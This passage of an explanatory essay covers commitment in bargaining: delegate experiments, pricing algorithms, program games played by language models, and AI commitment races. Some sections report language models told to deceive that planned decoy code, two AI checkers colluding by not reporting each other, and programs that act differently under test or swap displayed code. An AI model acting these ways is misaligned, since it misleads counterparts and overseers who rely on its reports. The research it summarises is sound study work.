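The seller's agent might also be friendly to obtain information or concessions. It might learn that the buyer could pay $500, but the script would still reject $455 and accept $460, so this information would be more useful to an agent that could change its demand. The buyer's agent might also offer to collect the machine in the hope of a better price, but that helps the seller only if the two sides agree on a price. Seeking information or concessions therefore makes more sense when the seller's agent can adjust the script or reveal it before the buyer leaves.

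The agent may also never have connected the script with its messages, for instance if it installed the script only to protect a minimum price. If the buyer's agent then holds out, the seller loses the $50 it would have earned without the script. So friendly messages, a permanent hidden script and no attempt to reveal it are more likely to result from an oversight than from a bargaining plan, at least in a single sale like this one. If the agent revealed the script just after the buyer's other options had expired, that would be much better evidence of a plan.

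A dishonest seller's agent in this sale would do better to claim a script it doesn't have. If the buyer's agent believes the claim, the seller gets $60, and if the buyer's agent holds out, the seller's agent can still take $50. *Lying about Delegation* studied a related tactic in an experiment where proposers could let a third party decide how to share money with a responder. The responder couldn't verify who had decided, so a proposer could make the decision and blame the third party. Because such claims are easy to make, a buyer's agent has little reason to believe a seller's agent that says it is bound by a script, even when that is true.

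### What happened when people bargained through delegates

Schotter and colleagues (2000), in *Bargaining through agents*, asked why bargaining often seems to break down in the real world when face-to-face bargaining is very efficient in the laboratory. They suggested that this is because real-world bargainers are usually acting for others. In their experiment, bargaining through delegates was substantially less efficient than bargaining between principals. This fits the danger in the sale, where a fixed demand can destroy a deal that both sides want, although inefficiency alone doesn't show that commitment was the cause.

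In *Strategic Delegation*, Fershtman and Gneezy (2001) ran an ultimatum game in which either side could have a delegate. Proposers got a larger share when they used one, whether or not they had chosen to. Commitment can't explain this, since a proposer in an ultimatum game already makes a final offer. Responders whose delegation was unobserved got a smaller share, because proposers thought delegates would be more willing to accept tough offers. One would expect the opposite from Koçkesen and Ok's argument. The seller in the machine sale also responds to offers, so a buyer who thinks like these proposers would push harder against a hidden script that can't give in.

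Binding commitments help responders in some conditions. *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025) studied credible commitments made before an ultimatum game. Responders took advantage of them, but less than the theory predicts.

### Binding that deters nobody

Setting a fixed rule may also help a person cooperate, even if the rule doesn't affect what anyone else chooses. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2022) tested this with groups of six. Each participant had 40 units of experimental money and could put 0, 2 or 4 into a common account in each of ten rounds. If the group contributed at least 120 units, everyone kept what they had left. Otherwise, there was a 90% chance that they would all lose it.

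In one version, participants chose one of five simple programs to play for them. Three always contributed a fixed amount, one contributed when the others had given little, and one contributed when the others had given a lot. In another version, participants set the rules of their own program. They chose the program before seeing what anyone else did and couldn't change it during the game, so the choice couldn't scare or persuade the others into contributing more.

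| Who played | Groups | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|
| People, choosing each round | 12 | 66.7% |
| Programs that participants chose | 15 | 87% |
| Programs that participants set up themselves | 8 | 87.5% |
| Three people and three programs | 16 | 68.8% |

Fernández Domingos and colleagues suggest that the programs kept people to their plans when they might have been tempted to give less. With so few groups, though, the difference could be due to chance. Most participants also said they would rather play for themselves next time. In another experiment they describe, people behaved just as fairly when they stated in advance what they would do in each situation as when they programmed a machine, which suggests that the fairness may come from deciding ahead of time. But in the negotiation and trading experiments they describe, people tended to program more selfish agents.

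A larger study, *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2025), found that fixed rules had a significant drawback. It put 460 people into 115 groups of four. A group that missed the target of 80 had a 50% chance of losing everything. Some participants could contribute only 0, 2 or 4 each round, while others could also choose 1 or 3. After the first game, each group played a surprise second game, for which participants with programs could change them.

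People with programs contributed something in more rounds than people playing for themselves. With three possible amounts, groups with programs also gave more in total than groups without them, but were no more likely to reach the target. With five possible amounts, about half of the groups with programs reached it, compared with 91% of those playing for themselves. People playing for themselves could adjust each round as the total approached 80. The programs could respond to what others gave, but their owners couldn't correct them when the group was on course to give too much or too little.

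Being able to revise the programs between games helped. When players had three possible amounts to give, groups using programs gave an average of 91.78 in the first game, well over the target, and 79.85 in the second. People whose programs had been in a failed group greatly increased their contributions in the second game, while groups that had failed without programs tended to give less.

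## Pricing rules that react on their own

Online shops have run fixed scripts against each other for years. A repricing tool checks competitors' prices and changes the shop's price by a rule written in advance, such as matching the cheapest seller or staying a cent below. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2023) treats such a rule as a short-run commitment. The rule may act every hour while the people who wrote it review it only once a month, so the shop's reactions are fixed between reviews.

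Brown and MacKay collected hourly prices for allergy medicines from the five largest online retailers in that category. Two retailers changed prices within an hour, one once a day, and two only early on Sunday mornings. When a slow retailer changed a price, the fast ones soon reacted. For the same products, the daily retailer charged about 10% more than the fastest one, and the weekly retailers charged about 30% more.

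### Why a rule that undercuts can raise prices

The fast retailers' algorithms may be raising prices everywhere, even though these retailers charge less than their rivals. *Are online prices higher because of pricing algorithms?*, from the American think tank Brookings, gives an example with two retailers in a market where the competitive price is $15. One installs a rule that always charges $3 less than the other. If the slower retailer charges $15, the rule sets a price of $12 and takes some of its customers. Without the rule, the slower retailer could win them back by cutting its price. With the rule, a cut to $13 only lowers the faster retailer's price to $10, and a rise to $16 raises it to $13. The gap is always $3, so the slower retailer has little reason to keep its price low. It might charge $20, which would put the faster retailer at $17, and every customer would then pay more than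 $15.

In Brown and MacKay's model, both retailers earn more than they would if they set prices at the same time, and the faster one charges less and earns more than the slower one. Brown and MacKay connect this to strategic delegation, with software in the role of the managers in Fershtman and Judd's model. They also fitted a version of the model to the allergy medicines. In their simulation, differences in pricing technology raised average prices by 5% and profits by 10% compared with simultaneous pricing, and reduced consumer surplus (the difference between what customers were willing to pay and what they paid) by 4%.

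The slower retailer in the example has to anticipate the rule and adjust to it. Two rules that only react to each other can push prices far too high. Brown and MacKay mention a book about flies that two sellers listed on Amazon. One charged 0.9983 times its rival's price, and the rival charged 1.270589 times the first seller's. Each round of updates raised both prices by about 27%, and the book eventually cost nearly $24 million. Either seller could presumably have switched off its rule, so the commitments were revocable, but nobody seems to have been checking.

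### Combining speed with commitment

Brown and MacKay (2025), in *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing*, ask what a firm can achieve if its algorithm is both faster than its rival and hard to change. Firm A has an algorithm. Firm B doesn't, and can change its price only at the start of each period. B maximises only its profit in the current period, so it can't take part in the usual kind of collusion, in which firms give up profit today to keep prices high later.

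The speed parameter, α, is the share of each period for which A's response to B's price is in effect. If B can reprice every hour and A every 15 minutes, A charges an opening price for the first 15 minutes and its response price for the other 45, so α is 0.75. When α is 0, the firms set prices simultaneously, and when it is 1, A responds instantly.

The parameter γ is the probability that A is stuck with its current algorithm at the start of a period. Otherwise, it can write a new one. A also discounts future profits, counting a unit of profit next period as β units today. These two numbers matter only through their product, βγ, which Brown and MacKay call commitment.

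When A writes its algorithm, it picks a target price for each firm, a for itself and b for B. The algorithm charges a at the start of every period and keeps charging it if B has chosen b. If B has chosen any other price p, the algorithm switches to R(p), the price that earns A the most in the short run against p. B will choose b only if no other price would earn it more. Writing B's own price first, the condition is that, for every p,

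B's profit at (b, a) ≥ (1 − α) × B's profit at (p, a) + α × B's profit at (p, R(p)).

The right-hand side is B's profit at (p, a) until the algorithm reacts and at (p, R(p)) afterwards. A faster algorithm leaves B less time to benefit from a price cut, so A can demand more of B. Subject to this condition, A chooses the targets that maximise the sum of its profit in the current period, given B's current price, and βγ/(1 − βγ) times its profit per period at the targets. With more commitment, A gives more weight to later periods, in which B will have adjusted to the algorithm.

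In Brown and MacKay's example, production costs nothing and each firm sells 1 − 0.75 × its own price + 0.5 × its rival's price.

| | A's price | B's price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither speed nor commitment | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Full commitment, no speed advantage | 1.14 | 1.05 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| Instant response, no commitment | 1.05 | 1.14 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Instant response and full commitment | 1.93 | 2.15 | 1.21 | 0.76 |
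| A cartel of both firms | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With commitment alone, A is the leader. It holds a high price and B raises its own price by less, which helps B more than A, just as hiring a gentler manager helped the rival more in the price market. With speed alone, A is the follower, and B leads with a higher price because it knows that A will respond. An algorithm with both commitment and speed can hold a high opening price like a leader and punish a price cut like a follower.

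B gains nothing by leaving the target price of 2.15. Its best alternative is 1.14, but the algorithm would respond with 1.05 and B would still earn 0.76. A does have a reason to cheat, because with B at 2.15 it could cut its own price to 1.38 and earn about 1.44 instead of 1.21. That would leave B with 0.17, so B would not charge 2.15 if it expected A to cheat. In Schelling's examples, commitment makes a threat believable. Here the threat is already believable because R(p) is A's best response, and A needs the commitment to make its restraint believable.

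Customers do worse under this algorithm than under a cartel. A cartel maximizes the firms' combined profit, so it sets both prices at 2.00. Firm A maximizes only its own profit and has to leave Firm B a profit of just 0.76, so it drives B's price above 2.00 to shift B's customers to its own product. Total sales fall from 1.00 to 0.98, and customers lose more from B's higher price than they gain from A's slightly lower one. The firms' combined profit falls from 2.00 to 1.97.

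With full commitment, B's price exceeds the cartel price only when α is above roughly 0.8, although A earns more than its cartel share once α passes about 0.5. The effect weakens slowly as more rivals are added. Against ten rivals, an instant and fully committed algorithm still keeps prices 18% higher than they would be under simultaneous pricing.

A marketplace seller may not control its own speed and commitment, because the platform can decide how often sellers update prices and switch pricing rules. Brown and MacKay calculate that a platform that cared only about two sellers' combined profits would give one of them full commitment and an α of about 0.8. A platform that cared only about the profit from its own product would keep maximum speed and commitment for itself.

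### A rival that never learns about the rule

So far, B has known exactly how the algorithm will respond. Brown and MacKay also consider the case where B sees only its own prices and profits and may not know that A exists. B keeps moving its price in whichever direction last increased its profit. If both firms did this while setting prices simultaneously, both would end up charging 1.00.

The target of 2.15 does not work against such a rival, because B moves in small steps and would stop at 1.14, where its profit stops rising. A therefore uses a smoother rule that charges a fixed fraction of B's price. With instant responses, the best fraction for A in this example is about 92%. B then earns 0.71 at a price of 1.00, 0.78 at 1.20 and 0.87 at 1.73, but only 0.85 at 2.00. B's experiments lead it to 1.73, while A charges 1.60 and earns 1.07, more than its share in a cartel. In a simulation with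 α at 0.7, prices settled after about 20 periods. Random changes in demand made the path less regular but did not change where prices settled on average.

A's pricing rule can influence its rival B even when the rule is hidden, because B faces it repeatedly and adjusts to its effects. This only works if A leaves the rule alone while B learns and B is free to try different prices. In the machine sale, the buyer had one offer left to make, so a hidden script could not influence the buyer. An AI agent that haggled with the same counterpart every day might be able to influence it in a similar way without disclosing its script.

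### Rules written by people and by language models

Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues (2026), in *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes*, tested what pricing rules people write. They recruited participants online and analysed 483 pairs of sellers. In each of 50 periods, the seller with the lower price sold one unit and earned that price, with ties settled at random. Prices were whole numbers from 2 to 10, and sellers had no costs.

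Each participant chose a starting price, a pricing rule to follow after making a sale and another to follow after missing one. These rules then updated the two sellers' prices in turn for 50 periods, during which participants could not change anything. Each pair played five such games and could revise their rules between games, after seeing the prices and average profits.

Hillenbrand and colleagues had a computer check every pair of the 67,068 distinct strategies the options allowed for equilibria. Two sellers who always charge 2 are in equilibrium, and each earns 1 per period on average. Every higher price, up to 10, can also hold in equilibrium if both sellers keep their price after a sale and match the other's price after failing to make one. At 10, each earns 5 per period. With prices set by hand, a seller could plan to undercut in the last period, the rival could plan to undercut just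 before that, and so on back to the start. The rules in this experiment can't refer to a particular period, so sellers can't make such plans.

The experiment varied what help participants received.

| Help for participants | Average market price |
|---|---|
| None | 3.43 |
| A neutral chatbot | 3.52 |
| A warning about price wars | 4.13 |
| The warning and a chatbot that encouraged high prices | 4.15 |
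| The warning and a menu of three ready-made rules | 4.26 |
| The warning and a button for a matching rule, with advice to start at 10 | 5.28 |

The neutral chatbot made no significant difference. In the group with the button, 40% of the rules were matching rules, compared with 8% in the unaided group. About a third of the unaided group's rules undercut, and two rules that keep undercutting each other soon reach the minimum price unless one resets. The button also had some effect on sellers who never saw it. When Hillenbrand and colleagues ran the button group's first-game rules against those of the unaided group, prices were 0.63 higher than when unaided sellers faced each other.

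They then gave the same task to language models, with instructions to maximise their own profit. Llama 3.3, a 2024 model from Meta, reached lower prices than unaided people. GLM-5, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, reached the highest prices of any group when it could reason at length before answering. In 15 pairs made up of GLM-5 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, both with reasoning on, the average price was 5.20, about the same as for people with the button. A wider mix of 75 pairs, many of which included models without reasoning, averaged 3.55. The reasoning models mostly chose high starting prices and matching rules, although their instructions recommended neither.

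These models did much the same thing as an AI agent that installs a fixed script. Two fixed demands for $60 would prevent the machine sale, whereas two matching rules that start at 10 give the sellers the highest possible joint profit. But every group in the experiment used fixed rules and none set prices period by period, so it is hard to tell how much being bound contributed to the high prices. The sellers also couldn't talk to each other, so they sent no friendly messages that a rule could contradict.

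### Choosing how fast to learn

Some pricing algorithms learn from results instead of following a fixed rule, but their owners can still commit through the settings. Askenazi-Golan, Plumb and colleagues (2026), in *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms*, study firms that choose only how fast their algorithms learn. In their example, each firm earns 8 if both charge a high price and loses 1 if both charge a low one. If only one charges the low price, it earns 9 and the other loses 3. Each firm does better with the low price whatever the other charges, so both algorithms eventually settle on it at any learning speed, and the firms' choice of speed can affect only what they earn before then.

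A firm can gain by using a pricing algorithm that learns more slowly, because cutting its own price quickly also speeds up its rival's cuts. Switching to the low price gains a firm 1 if its rival's price is high (9 instead of 8) and 2 if its rival's price is low (−1 instead of −3), so an algorithm that follows these gains cuts faster once its rival has started cutting. Suppose both firms start by charging the high price 90% of the time and the rival's learning rate is 1. The other firm then does best with a learning rate of about 0.91. When each firm chooses its best rate given the other's, both end up at about 0.48. More patient firms choose even slower algorithms.

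The best learning speed, like the best contract for a manager, depends on whether the firms' moves are strategic complements or substitutes. If they are substitutes, meaning that undercutting gains more against a high price than against a low one, a firm that learns faster slows its rival down, so both want to learn as fast as they can. Askenazi-Golan and colleagues prove that even with complements, slow learning is an equilibrium only for some payoffs and starting points.

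A rival doesn't need to see the learning rate for this to work, because its algorithm responds to what happens in the market. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) describes a related result by Arunachaleswaran and colleagues, who treat deploying an algorithm as a commitment by a leader. A "no-regret" algorithm does about as well over time as the best single price would have. If the leader uses any such algorithm and the follower roughly maximises its profit against it, prices rise above the competitive level.

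### What prices in the field can reveal

Evidence from real markets fits these models, but the effect of commitment is hard to isolate. The allergy-medicine retailers probably differ in more than speed. For example, the slow ones might charge 30% more partly because their customers are more loyal. The estimate that algorithms raised prices by 5% comes from a simulation that assumes the model is right.

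Assad and colleagues found that German petrol stations changed prices more often and charged more after adopting pricing algorithms. In their data on markets with two stations, prices were higher only when both had adopted them. As Brown and MacKay point out, this could mean that the stations were colluding or that both had committed to rules. Byrne and colleagues studied a market in which a legal settlement stopped one petrol retailer from quickly seeing and reacting to its rivals' prices, and found that differences in pricing speed raise prices. This is better evidence that speed matters, because the retailer didn't choose the change, but it doesn't show how firmly anyone was bound to a rule.

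Musolff found that third-party sellers on Amazon stick to their pricing rules to some degree, including rules that undercut a rival and then reset to a higher price. But researchers usually have to infer such rules from prices, and they can't tell from prices whether a seller could have changed its rule sooner or why it chose that rule. It is also unclear how common coercive pricing algorithms are. Gelman (2026), in *What's 'algorithmic coercion'*, reports that MacKay thinks online retailers and petrol stations may be using them, but that MacKay's research did not examine which companies do.

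Hillenbrand and colleagues recount a US Department of Justice allegation that RealPage's pricing software had a "governor" that applied price increases in full but replaced decreases with a lagged average. *Anticompetitive Interdependence in "Gullible" Pricing Algorithms* (Schwartz, 2026) describes a US Federal Trade Commission lawsuit over Project Nessie, a tool that Amazon allegedly built to predict whether other online shops would follow its price increases. A court refused to dismiss the claim in September 2024, but that does not establish that it is true. If it is, Amazon deliberately exploited the automatic reactions of its rivals' pricing algorithms, and the rivals had made themselves predictable by installing those algorithms.

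## Language models that submit programs instead of moves

In a program game, also called an open-source game, each player submits a program instead of a move. Unlike a repricing tool, which reacts to a rival's prices, each program receives the other's code and then chooses its player's move. A player can therefore make a commitment that depends on the other side's commitment. The seller's script in the machine sale can't do this, because it rejects any price below $460 whatever the buyer has installed.

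### A program that cooperates only with its copy

In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. With the payoffs in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025), each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so players who choose their moves directly both defect and get 1 each.

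In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz let the players submit programs instead of moves. His example is a program that compares the other program's text with its own, cooperates if they are identical and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, both programs cooperate and each player gets 3. If one player submits anything else, the texts differ, so the other player's program defects and the player who switched gets at most 1. Neither player can gain by being the only one to switch, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium of the program game, or a "program equilibrium".

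Readable code makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it, because two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium. It does not ensure a fair result either, because programs with readable code can support any feasible outcome that gives each player at least what that player could secure alone. In the machine sale, two matching programs could enforce $60 for the seller as easily as an even split.

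The copy-checking program is also brittle, because a renamed variable or an extra space makes two programs with the same logic defect against each other. Two developers who want to cooperate would have to agree on the exact text beforehand.

### Cooperating on proof or by simulation

Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, replaced the comparison of texts with a search for proof. One of their programs cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Two such programs cooperate with each other because of a theorem by the logician Martin Löb. According to the theorem, if a formal system can prove that a given statement is true if it is provable, the system can also prove the statement itself. "Both programs cooperate" is a statement of this kind, because a proof of it would make both programs cooperate. The two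 programs can therefore cooperate even if their texts differ, and neither will ever cooperate with a program that defects against it. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, used simulation instead. Oesterheld's program usually simulates how the other program would respond to it and copies that move. Occasionally it cooperates without simulating anything, which stops two such programs from simulating each other forever.

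Neither method is easy to use on ordinary software. No procedure can verify the behaviour of every possible program, as Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) note in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, recalls a 2013 tournament in which programs received each other's code. The top three ignored their opponents' code and played randomly. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, and independently Lin and colleagues, proposed having language models read the code, which works on any program but gives up certainty.

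### How well models read strategies

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner first tested whether models can predict what a program will do. They took 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma from a public Python library and asked models whether each one would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. They ran the programs to get the correct answers. To check that models weren't relying on names that reveal the strategy, such as "Tit For Tat", they also tested one version of the code with the class names replaced and another with nearly all names scrambled.

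| Model | Original code | Class names replaced | Nearly all names scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 86.3% | 87.6% | 81.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 75.1% | 75.1% | 65.6% |

These figures are for models that reasoned before answering. Some did much worse without that step. Mistral Small's score on the original code dropped from 79.7% to 40.2%. Models also made more mistakes on the 85 strategies that involve chance than on the 154 that don't.

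An accuracy of 88% would be enough to reward cooperation if a player cooperates whenever its model classifies the other program as cooperative, and defects otherwise. Against that player, a program that always cooperates gets 3 when the model classifies it correctly and 0 when it doesn't, for an average of 2.64. A program that always defects gets 5 when the model misclassifies it and 1 otherwise, for an average of 1.48. But nobody wrote the programs in the library to fool a reader, and the test covered only how they treat one very simple opponent. A player in a program game needs to know how the other program will treat its own, which is harder to work out.

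### Ten rounds of rewriting

In the second experiment, models wrote the programs. All players were copies of Kimi K2, a 2025 model from the Chinese company Moonshot. In each of ten rounds, a model wrote a private plan in prose and then turned it into a Python program, which played ten turns against the rival's program. Before writing, the model could read the full history of results and the rival's code from the previous round. The program could also read the rival's current code while it ran.

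The models played the repeated prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players move around a small grid collecting red and blue coins. A player gains one point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the rival's colour, the rival loses two. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner gave the models one of three instructions. The first was to maximise their score. The second was to do so as cooperatively as possible, without deceiving or harming the opponent, while defending themselves against exploitation. The third allowed deception wherever it helped, with a note that the opponent would see the code and that its logic or presentation could mislead.

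Programs inspected their rivals' code most in the first round and much less after that. The models still reacted to each other, but mainly by rewriting their own programs between rounds. The researchers used GPT-4o to classify the changes, and it labelled only 9.9% of programs after the first round as showing no response to the rival's previous program. Each program was binding for ten turns, after which the model that wrote it could replace it. In the prisoner's dilemma the programs became simpler, and many ended up as variants of tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move.

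A side experiment with DeepSeek-V3 tested whether cooperation requires identical code. Two models in each pair separately wrote programs that would cooperate if the other's code looked similar enough. The programs cooperated on 85.5% of moves, and on 305 of the 306 moves that followed mutual cooperation. The instructions also suggested cooperating at first and falling back on tit-for-tat, so it is hard to tell how much of the cooperation came from reading code.

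### How deceptive code fared

Models with permission to deceive tried to exploit their opponents most often, and they were the only type that often wrote programs meant mainly to mislead. They gained little from this and did not substantially outscore their opponents in either game. All three types earned the most against the cooperative type, which lost only a few points to the other two.

The researchers also simulated populations in which the more successful types became more common. In the Coin Game, the plain score-maximisers took over completely. In the prisoner's dilemma, a cooperative population and a deceptive one were both stable, so readable code did not always eliminate deception.

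Disguising a program's strategy may be difficult, as one example shows. In the ninth round of a Coin Game, a model given the deceptive instruction noticed that its rival followed a predictable rule. It planned to simulate the rival's next step and choose the best reply, and to hide this behind a decoy function that looked like a simple rule and comments that called it a "slightly improved greedy heuristic". The finished program contained neither the decoy nor the comments. It simulated the rival's step openly, under bland names such as "score_after", and any careful reader could have worked out what it did.

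The instructions for the programming step banned comments, which removed an easy way to mislead. More importantly, the code on display also chose the moves, so the trick had to be in that code. The private plan lets an observer establish intent, which is rarely possible. But the researchers had invited the deception, so the experiment doesn't show how often a model would attempt it unprompted. Stronger models may also be better at disguising code and at detecting the disguise.

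### Newer models and a public delegate

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, tested six more recent models, including versions of Google's Gemini 3, in four one-shot dilemmas. Every model defected throughout when nothing was added to the games. The researchers then tried four ways of supporting cooperation, including delegation to a mediator. The mediator plays for anyone who delegates to it, and everyone knows its full plan in advance.

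Suppose the mediator cooperates for both players if both delegate, and defects for a player who delegates alone. In this prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If one player delegates, the other gets 2 by delegating too and at most 1 by choosing its own move. This works like the copy-checking program, but the players don't need matching code, because the mediator chooses moves based on who has delegated.

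Mediation and contracts, under which players pay each other depending on their moves, were the most effective of the four. The models' explanations for their choices mostly cited self-interest as at least part of the reason. Cooperation became more common when the researchers simulated selection for higher payoffs. These models therefore seem able to identify the value of a binding delegate that both sides can inspect, even though they defect without one.

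### Strategies written in prose

A language model can also carry out a strategy that nobody has turned into code. In Glass's game, one player, the dictator, either splits a sum of 60 equally with a recipient or keeps all of it. Each player has a short document describing how they would act as dictator, and that choice may depend on the recipient's document. Claude Opus 4.6 read both documents and applied the dictator's. The game paired each of nine strategies as dictator with all nine as recipient, including itself, for 81 decisions.

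Mirror, which shares only with recipients who would share with it, scored highest. Always sharing came eighth and always taking came last. In Glass's scoring, each extra unit of money is worth less than the one before, so receiving a share raises a strategy's score about five times as much as giving one lowers it. A strategy can therefore share with several others to win one more share in return and still gain overall.

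When Mirror meets Mirror, the documents are consistent with both players sharing or both taking. The judge chose sharing, which Glass attributes to the judge rather than the strategy. Two other high-scoring strategies were willing to share with cooperators but refused to share with each other. One punishes anyone who shares with exploiters, including those who share with everyone, and the other punishes anyone who takes from these unconditional sharers. Reading each other's rules did not help because each rule required the punishment.

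Glass also had GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 judge the same pairs, and they agreed with the first judge on 79 and 78 of the 81 decisions, respectively. Three models mostly read the same short documents the same way, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to bind a subagent with written instructions. But the judges had no stake in the outcome, and no counterpart was trying to persuade them to make an exception.

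### How much the other side has to see

Real agents rarely see each other's complete workings. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when programs have only partial information about their opponents. They checked the theory with Lean, software that verifies mathematical proofs. In the experiments, a program receives a set of probabilities about which of eight programs it is facing. It cooperates if the probability that it is facing one it would cooperate with is above a threshold. The researchers varied this threshold, which they call caution, and the share of uncertainty about the opponent that the information removes, which they call transparency.

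Cooperation appeared suddenly as transparency rose. With caution at 0.8 and information based on how programs behave, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. With caution at 0.5, a transparency of 0.14 was enough, while programs that required certainty needed full transparency. The single sharp threshold depends on an assumption about an unsolved problem in logic. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still leads to full cooperation, but the pattern is less regular.

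Each side must also respond strongly enough to what it sees. *Parametric Open Source Games* (Todorov, ten Napel and Müller, 2026) models players who each adjust a number that makes them more likely to cooperate. Raising it also makes the other player more likely to cooperate, by a fraction γ as much. With the same payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and both players cooperating half the time, a player loses 1.5 per unit increase in its own probability of cooperating and gains 3.5 per unit increase in the other's. A selfish player therefore moves towards cooperation only if 3.5γ is greater than 1.5, so γ must exceed 3/7, or about 0.43. When players had to learn how strongly to respond, starting from zero, they did not reliably reach cooperation.

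Cooperation between AI systems can harm others. Duclaux and colleagues consider two systems that are supposed to check each other's work. Each might gain by reporting the other, but both would do better if neither reported than if both did. If the systems cooperate by not reporting each other, they collude against the people who rely on the checks, so those people may want the systems to know less about each other.

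### When the code on display is not what runs

Duclaux and colleagues also prove a result that applies to any commitment made by showing code. Suppose each player can always replace a program with another that looks the same to the other side but makes whatever move the player prefers. Leaving aside randomised choices, the only equilibrium outcomes are then those of the original game without programs. In the prisoner's dilemma, that means both players defect.

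With the copy-checking program, a player could display the agreed text but run a program that always defects, and get 5 instead of 3. If a failed swap makes the other program defect, swapping raises the player's expected payoff only when it succeeds more than half the time. A player who expects the other to swap has no reason to cooperate, so even two honest players would get 1 each if both expected a swap.

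An AI agent could edit a script after the other side has read it. It could also connect a different script to the channel for offers, or show one that reads its rule from a file the agent can change later. Testing the program instead of reading it doesn't fully solve the problem, because a program that can tell a test from a real negotiation could behave well in the test and differently in the negotiation. Duclaux and colleagues connect this to the worry that AI models recognise when someone is evaluating them.

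Readable code can therefore support cooperation only if it is certain to run, which means its owner must not be able to rewrite or replace it after inspection. In the program games above, the researchers ran the code themselves, so no player could swap in different code. Two AI agents negotiating over the internet have no third party to run their code unless they agree on one.

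## Two AI systems that each bind a successor to a demand

A commitment that is certain to be carried out can still ruin a deal if the other side has made one too. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), a research plan for the Center on Long-Term Risk, describes two AI systems bargaining over a resource. Each can bind a successor, an AI that will act in its place, to demand 60% of it. Each can check what the other has done only after a delay, so both may bind their successors before either learns of the other's commitment, and then neither successor can give way.

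### How often both would lock

Suppose the resource is worth 100 and the two systems split it evenly if neither has locked. A system that has not locked accepts 40 when it learns that the other has. The table shows what a system gets from each choice.

| | The other locks | The other does not lock |
|---|---|---|
| Lock in a demand for 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Do not lock | 40 | 50 |

If the other system locks with probability p, locking earns 60(1 − p) on average and not locking earns 50(1 − p) + 40p. Locking is better only if p is below 0.2. In the symmetric equilibrium, each system locks 20% of the time, so both lock 4% of the time. Each earns 48 on average, 2 less than if neither could lock.

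If two incompatible locks lead to a conflict in which each side loses 100 on top of the resource, locking earns 60(1 − p) − 100p. This is better than not locking only if p is below 1/15, or about 6.7%. In equilibrium, both systems lock about once in 225 times, and each averages 49.3. The more damaging conflict makes them lock so much less often that they lose less on average.

This result depends on each system correctly estimating how likely the other is to lock. If each puts that chance at only 5%, both will lock and the conflict is certain. In two other equilibria, one system always locks and the other never does. Each system prefers the equilibrium in which it is the one that locks, and if each expects that outcome, both lock and end up in conflict.

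### Racing to commit first

The delay matters because a system that has seen the other's lock would do best to accept 40. Each system therefore benefits from showing its lock as early as possible. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, described this pressure as a "commitment race". It arises among agents Kokotajlo calls consequentialists, which choose only by the expected consequences of their actions and disregard how a situation came about. Such agents are "bullies" because they make threats whenever they expect the victim to give in, and "cowards" because they give in to credible threats unless they have a reputation to protect.

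The standard illustration is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel wins, unless the other driver has just done the same, in which case they crash.

In a commitment race, being first depends partly on what the agents know, not only on clock time, because an agent can give way only to commitments it has learned about. Each agent therefore gains by committing early, before it learns or even thinks much about the others, though it is then more likely to make a mistake. As a group, the agents would do better to learn more before committing.

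In an example from Kokotajlo, two AI systems, neither trying to exploit anyone, each resolve to punish anyone who bullies them. But they define bullying by different rules for fair division from bargaining theory, the Nash and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions. When they meet many years later, each considers the other's demand an outrage, and they go to war. People seldom bind themselves this firmly, but an AI might be able to do so by editing its own code. Kokotajlo did not think such disasters were the default outcome and was not certain the problem was big, but thought the stakes justified much more work on it.

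### A lock that gives way to other locks

A system could try to avoid conflict by using a conditional lock, under which its successor demands 60 but withdraws the demand if the other side has locked in an incompatible one. DiGiovanni warns that this may not work, because the other side could see the condition and exploit it by making a high demand. Each system might then decide to keep its lock unconditional.

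With the numbers above, two systems with conditional locks would both withdraw and get 50 each. A system with a conditional lock gets 60 against one with no lock and 40 against one with an unconditional lock. This is never worse than having no lock, so both systems might as well have a conditional one. But a system with an unconditional lock gets 60 against one with a conditional lock, and two systems with unconditional locks still get nothing. These are the same four payoffs as in the table, with "conditional lock" in place of "do not lock". The symmetric equilibrium is therefore also the same, and in 4% of cases both systems lock unconditionally.

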